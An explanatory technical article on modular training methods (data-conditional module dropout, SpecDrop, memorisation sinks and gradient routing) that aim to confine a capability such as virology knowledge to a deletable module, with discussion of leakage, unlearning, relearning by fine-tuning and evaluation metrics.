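# Masking forward passes or masking gradients to tie a capability to a removable module

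## What does it take for deleting a module to remove one capability and no other?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually on every subject at once. Its knowledge of cookery, tax law and virology therefore ends up spread over the same parameters, with no separate part for virology. Modular training methods try to create such a part. They reserve a set of parameters for one capability before training begins, train the network so that the capability develops in those parameters, and delete them afterwards. A forward mask controls where the capability develops by switching off parts of the network while it processes an example, depending on the example's subject. A gradient mask lets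 the whole network run but restricts which parameters training can change in response to the example.

Most of the interest in removable capabilities comes from dual-use knowledge, which has both good and harmful uses. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give the example of vaccine manufacture, which shares some know-how with biological weapons. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or put a classifier in front of it, but the knowledge stays in the model, and prompts written to get around the refusal can still reach it. The developer can also reserve the stronger model for trusted customers, but then everyone else has a weaker model for every purpose. With removable capabilities, one training run could produce a model that knows advanced virology for a vetted biosecurity laboratory, and the same model without the virology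 for everyone else. Four modules, each included or left out, give sixteen possible models, which would take sixteen runs to train separately. In an accompanying blog post, Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on it, has not applied it to production models.

### One training step

Take a model that has the words "the patient tested positive for" and must predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In the forward pass the text runs through the network's layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before, and the last layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss measures the error. For language models it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: a probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.05 a loss of 3.0.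 In the backward pass an algorithm named backpropagation works from the loss back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus, and finds for each parameter how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. These derivatives together are the gradient. The update then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

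Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

Backpropagation does not use the subject of a text to choose which parameters to change. It trains all layers on one loss. *SOLO* (2026), a paper on an alternative to backpropagation, explains that the same output error reaches every layer, though the path back differs with depth. When a batch mixes virology and recipes, the gradient is the sum of their contributions. Each parameter moves by that sum, so its final value can't be used to work out how much each subject contributed.

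Forget data teach the capability to be removed, and retain data are all the data whose capabilities should be kept. The module is the set of parameters reserved for the forget capability, and the core is every parameter that stays when the module is deleted. A module can be spread across the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserves a small part of every layer, in one experiment 64 of 4,096 hidden units and one of 32 attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in the text). Ablation means deleting the module after training, or setting its parameters or its output to zero. Roland and colleagues use "core" and "retain" differently. Their "core" data are general text, and their "retain" data are the specialised subjects whose modules a given version of the model keeps. Both count as retain data as defined here.

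### Leakage and dependence

Suppose someone deletes a tenth of the neurons in an ordinarily trained network to try to remove its knowledge of virology. The remaining neurons were updated on the same virology text, so they retain much of that knowledge. The deleted neurons also contributed to the network's performance on recipes and tax law, so it gets worse at both.

Better ways of choosing which neurons to delete are of limited help. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, cite earlier work in which models pruned of a concept relearned it very quickly, and suggest that the exact sub-network behind a task may be very hard to find after training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue more generally that trained models are not organised in a way that makes it easy to remove a capability afterwards. These difficulties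 are the reason to choose the module before training and control what it learns.

Even then, deletion can go wrong in two ways. One is leakage, the part of the removed capability that the core learned and that therefore survives ablation. Shilov and colleagues measure it for unlabelled forget data, which are not masked. They work out how many forget tokens an ordinary model would need in its training data to match the ablated model's performance on the forget subject, then divide by the number of unlabelled forget tokens in the run. In one run with 144 million unlabelled forget tokens, the ablated model performed as well on the forget subject as an ordinary model with 965,000 forget tokens in its training data, a leakage of about 0.7%.

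The opposite fault is dependence on the module, where retained tasks rely on its output and ablation damages them. This can happen even if the module holds no knowledge that those tasks need, because later layers adjust during training to inputs that include the module's output, and ablation changes those inputs. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on gradient routing, describes the effect as a shift in the model's internal activations. The effect can be large. In one of Cloud and colleagues' models, ablating the virology module raised the loss on ordinary web text more than the loss on virology text.

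Leakage, where the capability remains in the core after deletion, and harm to retained tasks are each easy to avoid if the other is ignored. Deleting a module that never took part in the computation does not harm retained tasks, but it leaves the whole capability in the core. Deleting the entire network eliminates leakage, along with every retained task. A low figure for either fault is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for the other.

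Some of the capability will survive ablation under any method. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, on only the handwritten digits 0 to 4. Its codes still allowed accurate reconstruction of the digits 5 to 9. *Selective modularity* calls this kind of link between capabilities entanglement. General biology text also teaches some virology, and the core will learn that much from the retain data alone. The fair comparison for an ablated model is therefore a model trained without the forget data, which may still have a good deal of the capability.

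### Filtering and unlearning as reference points

Developers can produce that comparison model by data filtering, which means removing the forget data from the training set and training from scratch on the rest. If the labels are perfect, nothing can leak from the forget data into the model, because no forget example produced an update. The model also has no removable module that other tasks could depend on. Researchers in this field treat filtering as the gold standard for removal, and a modular method does well if its ablated model comes close to the filtered one.

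Data filtering has two drawbacks that motivate the search for alternatives. First, each filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who wants five sets must train five models. Second, filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology with 98% recall but only 44% precision, which means it catches nearly all the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Using it removes over 8% of the training data. A classifier that flagged fewer documents would remove less harmless text but miss more hazardous text, which the model would then learn.

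The other reference point is unlearning after training, which starts from a finished model that has learned everything and tries to take something back out. Its formal aim is the filtered model again. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write it as

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{M}, D_f) \approx \mathcal{A}(D_r)$$

where the procedure $\mathcal{U}$ takes the trained model $\mathcal{M}$ and the forget data $D_f$, and the result should behave like a model that the training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produced from the retain data $D_r$ alone. A guarantee that the two are statistically indistinguishable is computationally infeasible for large language models, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), so practical methods approximate. Most of them fine-tune the model on the forget data, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes, often by gradient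 ascent, which reverses the direction of the update so that the loss on those data rises. The damage does not always stay within the target. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites studies in which removal also affected knowledge that the forget and retain data share.

The larger problem is that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. Xu and colleagues made the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B unlearn a set of research abstracts and program code. With one common variant of gradient ascent, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to about 77%. That is a harsh test, since the attacker has the data that the model was meant to forget, and the initial drop was modest. But Shilov and colleagues found the same fragility when they compared unlearning with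 filtering. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of biology and other text until the biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the internal representations of forget data, and 325 to 350 steps for filtered models. RMU had evidently suppressed the use of the knowledge without removing it from the model's parameters.

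### Measuring removal and damage

The basic measures are losses on held-out text. Forget loss is the average loss on forget text, and it should be high after ablation. If it rises from 2.0 to 3.0, the model's typical probability for the correct next token drops from about 13.5% to 5%. Retain loss is the average loss on retain text, and it should stay about the same. A change from 2.50 to 2.52 is slight (8.2% to 8.0%), while a jump to 3.5 would mean that other tasks had depended heavily on the module. A high forget loss can mislead, because an ablated model may merely assign tiny probabilities to a few relevant tokens. Shilov and colleagues therefore fit a correction to the model's output scores after training and report the corrected loss.

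A difference of 0.1 in loss means little on its own, since early in training a model gains that much quickly and later on only at great expense. Roland and colleagues convert losses into compute. They train a baseline, an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each subject about a hundred times along the way, and fit a curve $L(s)$ that gives the loss after $s$ training steps. The compute ratio of another model with loss $\ell$ is then

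$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

The compute ratio is the share of its training that the baseline needed to reach the ablated model's loss. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and reached the ablated model's forget loss at step 4,000, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the ablated model matches the baseline, and a lower ratio means it is weaker, so the ratio should stay near 1 on retained subjects and fall on the forget subject.

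Converting loss to a compute ratio matters because loss curves differ in steepness, so the same relative gap in loss can correspond to quite different gaps in learning. Roland and colleagues fit curves of the form $L(s) = A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$. If the offset $s_0$ is negligible, a loss 5% above the baseline's corresponds to a compute ratio of 0.61 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 0.38 when $\alpha$ is 0.05.

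Ideally, the compute ratio on the forget subject would be zero, but filtered models do not reach that. On children's stories sorted by topic, Roland and colleagues' filtered models scored 0.78 on topics excluded from their training data, presumably because predicting any children's story takes mostly the same skills. An ablated model that scored 0.80 on those topics would therefore have leaked very little. Rathi and Radford report the same idea as a slowdown. Their largest model trained on data filtered to remove medical text matched a baseline that had used about 7,000 times less compute. The two scales are not interchangeable, because Roland and colleagues follow a single baseline run while Rathi and Radford interpolate between finished models of different sizes.

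Elicited forget performance tests for suppression. Roland and colleagues fine-tune the ablated model briefly on forget data, take the lowest validation loss it reaches, and convert that loss into a compute ratio as before. On the children's stories, a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains for maximum uncertainty on the forget data, rose from 0.84 to 0.98 after this fine-tuning, nearly level with the baseline. The filtered models rose from 0.78 to 0.87 even though they had nothing to suppress, so some recovery is normal and the filtered model's figure is again the one to compare with. In the experiments on scientific text and code, the fine-tuning sample is 512 sequences, or about half a million tokens, which is roughly 1.3% of the data an 800-million-parameter model was trained on for each forget subject. The small sample represents an attacker with limited means. Roland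 and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or compute could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

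## How does dropping modules according to the data tie a capability to one of them?

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at every step. Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012, switching off half the units at a time so that no unit could rely on particular others being present. The selection ignores the content of the example, so over a long run every unit is on for about the same share of virology texts as of recipes. Dropout therefore does not steer virology towards particular units.

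Random dropout may even scatter knowledge more widely. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with and without dropout and then tried to edit the facts they had stored. The editing technique MEND worked slightly better on the models trained without dropout, while another technique, ReFT, worked equally well on both. They hypothesize that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, whereas a removable module needs the fact to be stored in one place. The evidence is thin, since MEND's success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

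In data-conditional module dropout, the example's label decides which modules run. Take one layer whose output is the sum of a core part and a module part:

$$h = f_{\text{core}}(x) + m(c)\, f_{\text{mod}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $c$ is the example's label, and the mask $m(c)$ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. The chain rule gives the two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{mod}}} = m(c)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial f_{\text{mod}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{mod}}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{core}}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial f_{\text{core}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{core}}}$$

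If $m(c)$ is 0, the module's gradient is zero, so the module learns nothing from the example. The formula for the core's gradient doesn't contain the mask, but the gradient still changes because $\partial L/\partial h$ depends on $h$, which now lacks the module's contribution. Suppose the layer should output 10, and the core supplies 6 and the module 3. The core learns from an error of 1 when the module is on and 4 when it is off, and in that case training pushes the core to make up the full 4 by itself.

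### Dropping the module or dropping the core

A forward mask can switch off either the module on retain data or the core on forget data. These two uses are easy to confuse, but they prevent different faults.

If the mask drops the module on retain data, such as recipes, those texts run through the core alone, while virology texts run through the core and the module together. The core is therefore trained on retain data without the module, just as it will run after ablation, so the retained tasks cannot come to depend on the module. Virology knowledge can still leak into the core, because every virology text updates the core too. The module reduces this leakage only indirectly, because once it predicts virology well, little error remains for the core to learn from.

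If the mask drops the core on forget data, virology texts run through the module alone. The core gets no update from those texts, so it can't learn virology from labelled forget data. But the module can't use the core's grammar or general knowledge and has to learn its own from virology texts. This mask also doesn't prevent the core from depending on the module. If the module stays on for recipes, the core may learn to rely on it there.

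### One expert per domain

DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues published in 2022, applies both masks to part of the network. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately. DEMix replaces the feed-forward part with several copies, called experts, one for each domain, such as encyclopaedia articles or program code. A text's domain tag determines which expert runs, and the others stay off. Every text runs through the same attention heads.

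If the module is the encyclopaedia expert, ablating it leaves the output for every other domain unchanged, because no other domain ever used that expert. Leakage can occur only through the shared layers, which train on all domains.

Prediction gets worse, however. Wang and Lei (*SpecDrop*, 2026) trained small language models of 30 million parameters on seven kinds of document and compared their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. DEMix reached 53.3, while a model with the same seven feed-forward blocks, all running on every text at equal weight, reached 46.8. Part of the gap probably comes from size, since DEMix uses only one of its seven blocks on any given text. Wang and Lei also left out the original design's option to blend several experts when the finished model runs.

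Many large language models already use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which a learned router picks the expert for each token. This does not reliably put different subjects in different experts. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) cites earlier findings that such experts mostly specialise in low-level features of syntax, and that different experts often hold the same knowledge. A developer who wants to know which expert holds virology therefore has to assign it to one.

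### Neurons reserved for particular examples

Maini and colleagues applied the same idea at a much finer scale in 2023 with example-tied dropout, which reserves neurons in an image classifier for single training examples. Some of the network's channels run on every image. The rest form a pool for memorisation, and each training image has its own fixed subset of that pool, which runs only when that image appears. After training, they set the whole pool to zero. This is meant to remove what the network memorised about individual images and keep the general features in the shared channels.

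The method improved test accuracy on the original paper's nine-layer network, but in Wang and Lei's experiments it lowered accuracy on the much deeper ResNet-110 from 74.5% to 63.7%. They kept the original protocol and did not tune it. Their version set half of every block's channels to zero at test time, which is a severe change to a network with 54 consecutive blocks.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan adapted the idea to language models, which often memorise texts that occur many times in their training data. Verbatim copies raise privacy and copyright problems, but the model also learns general skills from the repeated texts, so filtering them out removes useful training data. In the main experiment, they trained a model of 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories seen once and 100 stories seen 128 times each. In every feed-forward layer, 70% of the neurons were active for all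 stories, and the other 30% were memorisation sinks. For each story, a random number generator seeded with the story's identifier switched on 30% of the sinks, the same ones every time the story appeared.

This mask drops modules on other texts' data and never drops the core, so the shared neurons are also updated on the repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the memorised text still ends up in the sinks because of forgetting. A network memorises a story a little each time it appears, then partly forgets it as updates from other stories interfere. General skills are not lost this way because many stories reinforce them. A story's sinks are off most of the time, so they avoid most of the interference. Once they hold the story, its loss is low when it next appears, and the shared neurons get only small updates towards memorising it again.

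One test of this tracked the loss on a story that recurred every 40 steps. In ordinary training, the loss kept swinging. With sinks, the swings were smaller late in training and the loss stayed lower. The fraction of active sinks matters for the same reason. Isolation broke down when 70% of the sinks were active on each story, presumably because each sink was then active on too many other stories.

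With all the sinks removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained model, and better than one that had never seen the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In larger tests, with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new stories. Much of the memorised text therefore leaked into the core. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could extract it.

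The method also depends on each story having the same identifier every time it appears. It tolerated wrong identifiers in up to 10% of appearances, but isolated the stories much less well at 50%. Deleting the whole pool is also easier than deleting one text. According to the project page for *Memorization Sinks*, targeted removal is future work. Since each sink runs on about 30% of all stories, deleting one story's sinks would also remove neurons that thousands of other stories use.

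Ghosal and colleagues compared forward and gradient masking directly, though only in the small setting with children's stories. For gradient masking, they split each feed-forward layer into memorisation neurons, which only the repeated stories updated, and general neurons, which only the other stories updated. All neurons ran on every story. This model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary one even with nothing removed. Removing the memorisation neurons made it worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. They attribute this to the memorisation neurons still contributing to every output in the forward pass, so the general neurons learned to work alongside them.

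The loss of general skill comes largely from the choice of data. The repeated stories made up 39% of the text processed in training and came from the same source as the test stories, so gradient masking kept the core from learning from text that would have improved its general skill. A developer who removes virology wants to keep the core from learning from the virology data. The dependence on the removed neurons is a more general problem, because it arises whatever the forget data are about.

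### Graded weights instead of on and off

SpecDrop (August 2026) relaxes the all-or-nothing mask. A network with $K$ parallel branches runs all of them on every input and weights each branch according to the input's category. The branch assigned to that category gets the active weight $p_a$, and all others get a smaller inactive weight $p_i$.

An assignment matrix $A$, with a row for each category and a column for each branch, records which branch belongs to which category. The entry $A_{ck}$ is 1 if branch $k$ belongs to category $c$ and 0 otherwise. Wang and Lei fill it in before training by dealing out the categories in turn, and never change it. The order makes little difference: with randomly shuffled assignments, accuracy on their main image task was 78.7% instead of 79.2%. The weight of branch $k$ for category $c$ is then

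$$p_k(c) = A_{ck}\,p_a + (1 - A_{ck})\,p_i$$

and the layer adds up the branch outputs $h_k$ with these weights and divides by a constant:

$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(c)\,h_k, \qquad S = p_a + (K-1)\,p_i$$

$S$ is the same for every category because each has exactly one assigned branch. Dividing the weights by $S$ makes them add up to 1, so the merged output has the scale of a single branch. This makes it possible to add a shared expert, an extra branch that is always on at full weight and belongs to no category.

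In the main image experiment, $K$ is 20, $p_a$ is 0.7 and $p_i$ is 0.3, so $S$ is 6.4. The assigned branch contributes 0.7/6.4, or about 11%, of the merged output, and each other branch contributes just under 5%. The weights start out equal and move gradually to these values during training.

Despite its name, the version that Wang and Lei use drops nothing at random. They also tried a random version, in which $p_k(c)$ is the probability that a branch is on. In that version, dividing by the constant $S$ also makes the average at the point where the branches merge equal to the one the finished model uses, which dividing by the number of branches that happen to be on would not do. The random version reached only 64.6% on the main task, although it also used more extreme probabilities (0.9 and 0.1).

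The reason to expect specialisation is a theorem about gradients. By the chain rule, an example's gradient for branch $k$ is the branch's weight divided by $S$, times a base gradient that does not contain the weight. A branch therefore gets larger updates from its own category than from any other, by the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \partial L/\partial \theta_k \rVert \mid \text{assigned category}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \partial L/\partial \theta_k \rVert \mid \text{other category}\big]} = \frac{p_a}{p_i}$$

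The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that, for a given input, the base gradient does not depend on which branches are on. This is only approximately true in the random version, because switching a branch off changes the output and therefore the error. With fixed weights there is no random switching, so the assumption is not needed. The second is that all categories produce base gradients of equal average size, which stops being true as soon as the branches specialise and their errors diverge.

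With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the predicted ratio is 2.3. Wang and Lei compare it with pruning sensitivity, the change in a category's accuracy when one branch of the finished network is set to zero. In one training run, zeroing a category's own branch changed its accuracy 1.87 times as much, on average, as zeroing another branch. Over three runs, the ratio was 2.02. The direction agrees with the theorem, but pruning sensitivity measures accuracy rather than gradients, and Wang and Lei call the link between the two heuristic.

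The ratio applies to single examples. Each branch has one category of its own and nineteen others, so if every category has the same number of images, the branch receives 0.7 units of update from its own category for every 5.7 from the rest. Only about a ninth of its training signal comes from the capability it is supposed to hold.

### Results on images

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five, such as five kinds of flower. Wang and Lei gave each superclass a branch and gave each network about 1.7 million parameters. Besides accuracy, they report alignment, the share of superclasses for which zeroing the assigned branch does more harm than zeroing any other. The last column of the table shows a control in which every model chooses only among the five classes of the correct superclass.

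| Network | Weights (own / other) | Accuracy | Alignment | Accuracy, choice limited to the superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-110 | no branches | 74.5% | – | 85.2% |
| 20 branches, no routing | equal | 63.1% | 3% | 78.5% |
| 20 branches, all-or-nothing | 1 / 0 | 57.7% | 100% | – |
| 20 branches and shared expert, all-or-nothing | 1 / 0 | 77.0% | – | – |
| 20 branches, SpecDrop | 0.7 / 0.3 | 79.2% | 68% | 79.2% |

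All-or-nothing routing without a shared expert gave the worst accuracy. Each image passes through a single branch that is only 4 to 14 channels wide and has trained on a twentieth of the images. Adding a shared expert raised accuracy by 19 points. With the same shared expert, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reached 77.4%, which is within the noise of the all-or-nothing figure. All-or-nothing routing therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy here as long as some part of the network learned from every image.

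The alignment scores are weaker evidence than they seem. All-or-nothing routing scores 100% by construction, because deleting a branch cannot affect an image that never passes through it. The 3% for the network without routing is also close to what one should expect. Its branches start out interchangeable, so even if each had specialised perfectly, their specialities would have no reason to match the numbering that the score uses. SpecDrop's 68%, however, does show that training can place a capability in a branch chosen beforehand, with only a modest difference in weights.

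Wang and Lei used a vision transformer of 22 million parameters on ImageNet, with the 1,000 classes divided into 46 groups. The model had a shared expert and weights near 0.6 and 0.4. Alignment was 100%, although the assigned branch contributed only about 3% of the merged branch output. Accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 73.4% for the same network with equal weights and 76.4% for an ordinary vision transformer.

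SpecDrop has an advantage in these comparisons because it receives the correct superclass with each test image, which rules out 95 of the 100 answers on CIFAR-100. When the control gives the other networks the same help, the ordinary network outperforms SpecDrop, with 85.2% on CIFAR-100 and 83.7% on ImageNet. SpecDrop's lead over equal weights on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 16 points to less than one, and on ImageNet equal weights score higher, at 81.4% to SpecDrop's 81.0%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the superclass label. Wang and Lei accept this and present the modular structure as the method's contribution.

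Because the weights depend on the label, the finished model needs a label for every input. On CIFAR-100, using equal weights at test time lowered the trained model's accuracy by 70 points. Incorrect labels are about as harmful. Accuracy fell to 63.1% when 81% of the labels were right, and to 4% when only 5% were right.

### Results on text

Routing did not improve performance on text. On the seven kinds of document, SpecDrop had a perplexity of 45.4, compared with 45.3 for the same network with equal weights. In a repeat with 125 million parameters, SpecDrop was worse by a similarly small margin. Wang and Lei also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, on instructions in 20 subject groups. The branches were small trainable additions to the frozen model. The score for overlap with reference answers was 0.511 with routing and 0.509 without.

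Wang and Lei attribute the difference between images and text to images having cleaner categories. A photograph belongs to one superclass, but 56% of the 512-token passages in their validation text covered two or more topics. SpecDrop did no better on single-topic passages, and the correlation was practically zero, although one might expect a benefit there if mixed passages were the cause. They reply that the damage happens during training, across the whole data set. The control on images suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a superclass label rules out most of the possible answers, while knowing that a text comes from Wikipedia does little to narrow down its next word.

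The lack of a gain is not a drawback for removing capabilities, since the aim is to place knowledge in specific modules without losing performance. Alignment was 94% on the seven kinds of document, with almost no increase in perplexity, but only 22% on the instruction data, where it varied widely between runs.

### Deleting a branch

When Wang and Lei set a branch to zero throughout the CIFAR-100 network, accuracy on the superclass assigned to it fell to exactly zero for 17 to 19 of the 20 superclasses, depending on the run. Accuracy also fell to zero in 13 to 29 of the 380 pairings of a branch with a superclass not its own. On average, the other superclasses lost about half as much accuracy as the assigned one. Most of the assigned superclasses started near 79% and lost everything, so the average loss for the others must have been around 40 points.

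The damage occurs because the inactive weight $p_i$ is above zero, so the module stays on for retain data and the rest of the network trains with its output present. The same weight lets forget data update every other branch, so the design also allows leakage.

In a small text model without a shared expert, narrow subjects depended mostly on their own branches, while general web text relied on all seven. Zeroing Wikipedia's branch raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 43 points, while the changes from zeroing the six other branches, one at a time, added up to 8. For CommonCrawl, a broad sample of web pages, zeroing its own branch raised perplexity by 26 points, and the changes from zeroing the other six added up to 43, an average of about 7 per branch.

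All-or-nothing weights (1 and 0) with a shared expert would avoid this harm, since a deleted branch would never have been used for the other categories. In a series of smaller runs on text with a shared expert, however, these weights raised perplexity to 61.4, from 55.1 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The shared expert would also have learned from the forget data, and zeroing a branch does not show how much the shared expert retained. Wang and Lei report no fine-tuning after deletion, so it is unknown how quickly fine-tuning would restore a deleted category.

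## How does masking gradients tie a capability to a module?

With a gradient mask, the whole network runs on virology texts, but the mask blocks the updates that training on them would make to the core. Cloud and colleagues call this technique gradient routing. It lets the module build on whatever the core computes. A forward mask that switches the core off on virology texts also keeps the core from learning them, but the module then has to predict virology alone.

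Take a layer that again adds a core part and a module part, this time with both always on:

$$h = f_{\text{core}}(x) + f_{\text{mod}}(x)$$

The gradient mask $g(c)$ depends on the example's label $c$ and appears only in the core's update:

$$\widetilde{\nabla}_{\theta_{\text{core}}} = g(c)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial f_{\text{core}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{core}}}, \qquad \widetilde{\nabla}_{\theta_{\text{mod}}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial f_{\text{mod}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{mod}}}$$

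The tilde marks a gradient after masking, and $g(c)$ is 0 for virology and 1 for everything else. Suppose the layer should output 10, and the core supplies 6 and the module 3. With any gradient mask, the error is 1. On a virology text, training uses that error to update only the module. If a forward mask removed the core instead, the error would be 7.

### Weights on the backward pass

The general definition covers any network. It treats the network as a graph of operations, in which each node computes a value and edges carry that value to later nodes. Ordinary backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss with respect to a node's output by adding up the contributions of all the nodes that use that output. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight:

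$$\delta_v = \sum_{u} \alpha_{v \to u}\, \delta_u\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $\delta_v$ is the masked derivative of the loss with respect to the output of node $v$, and $u$ runs over the nodes that use that output. The last factor is the ordinary derivative of $u$ with respect to $v$. The weight $\alpha_{v \to u}$ belongs to the edge from $v$ to $u$ and can differ between examples. The calculation starts at the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works backwards.

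If every weight is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient and a weight of 0.5 halves it. A negative weight reverses it, so the parameters behind that edge move in the direction that increases the loss on this example. Each step uses the weighted result of the step before, so a zero also blocks the gradient to everything further back that affects the loss only through that edge.

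The mask weights don't affect the forward pass, so the network's predictions and loss are the same as without a mask. Any standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) still works.

Storing a separate weight for every edge and every example would take a lot of memory, so Cloud and colleagues give all examples of one kind the same weights and mask only a few places, such as the outputs of certain neurons. The extra multiplications then take almost no compute compared with the network's matrix multiplications. An example's kind can depend on a single token, a whole document or, in a reinforcement-learning experiment, how an episode of a simple game ended.

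### The stop-gradient code

PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, computes gradients automatically, so a programmer doesn't have to write out the recursion. It is enough to change how each layer's output enters the next layer. The code that Cloud and colleagues give for this amounts to the following:

```python
def forward(self, x, masks):
    for i, layer in enumerate(self.layers):
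        out = layer(x)
        live = masks[i] * out
        fixed = (1 - masks[i]) * out.detach()
        x = live + fixed
    return x
```

The function takes a batch of examples `x` and a list of masks, one for each layer. The loop runs each layer in order with `out = layer(x)`, then splits the output into two shares, `live` and `fixed`. In `fixed`, `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes PyTorch treat them as constants, so no gradient flows back through them. The sum of the two shares becomes the input to the next layer, and the function returns the sum from the last layer.

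Suppose a neuron outputs 5 and its mask is 0.25. The output is split into shares of 1.25 and 3.75, which add up to 5, so the mask doesn't change the next layer's input. The second share is detached, so the gradient flows back only through the first, and the neuron gets a quarter of its usual gradient. With a mask of 0, the whole 5 is in the detached share and the neuron gets no gradient. With a mask of −0.75, the shares are −3.75 and 8.75, which still add up to 5, but the gradient is reversed and has three quarters of its usual strength.

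### Handwritten digits in two halves of a code

The simplest demonstration uses an autoencoder for handwritten digits. Its encoder turns each image into 32 numbers, and its decoder redraws the image from them. Cloud and colleagues trained it on all ten digits and masked gradients only at the 32 numbers. For the digits 0 to 4, gradients from the reconstruction error could flow back only through the first 16 numbers, and for 5 to 9 only through the last 16. The encoder's earlier layers still learned from every digit.

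To test the split, they trained two more decoders, called certificates, each to redraw all ten digits from one half of the code. Training the certificates didn't change the encoder. If the main decoder can redraw a digit from the full code but a certificate can't redraw it from one half, that half lacks usable information about the digit. The certificate for the last 16 numbers had an average error per pixel of 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on 0 to 4, where it drew nearly the same picture every time.

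Routing did not achieve this by itself. The training loss had two extra terms:

$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.003 \sum_{k=1}^{32} |z_k| + 0.1\, L_{\text{correlation}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the $k$-th number of the code. The middle term, an L1 penalty, pulls all 32 numbers towards zero. The last term penalises correlations between the two halves. The table gives the errors of the certificate for the last 16 numbers under different training settings, averaged over 20 runs.

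| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate main decoder for each group of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| No routing, trained on 5–9 only, weaker L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

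Without penalties, the certificate failed on both groups or succeeded on both, depending on whether the groups shared a main decoder. The paper does not explain this difference. Neither outcome is a split, and the penalties without routing did not produce one either.

The form of the loss suggests why the method needs both the mask and the L1 penalty. The mask applies only to the reconstruction error, so when the image is a 3, that error doesn't train the last 16 numbers to help redraw it, but the L1 penalty still pulls them towards zero. Without the penalty, what the encoder has learned about strokes from the digits 5 to 9 also leaves information about the 3 in those numbers. Even training on the digits 5 to 9 alone needed an L1 penalty before the code stopped carrying information about the other digits, as the last row of the table shows.

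Cloud and colleagues say that separating the digits is "unnatural" for such a network and takes heavy regularisation, meaning penalties of this kind. With other settings, the certificate was still worse on one group than on the other, but the pictures differed less strikingly. The researchers repeated the experiment with an image classifier on CIFAR-100, sending 50 of the 100 classes to each half of its channels. The channels split too, but accuracy fell considerably, and from rough checks, they attributed the drop to the routing rather than the penalty.

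The target can be even smaller than half a code. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed every occurrence of the word "California" to a single one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, they sampled five texts while adding a constant to that number, and four mentioned California. The number also became linked with related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the mask applied only to "California". This link is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models usually represent related words in similar ways, so a number that stands for "California" should partly stand for those words too.

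### Expand, Route, Ablate

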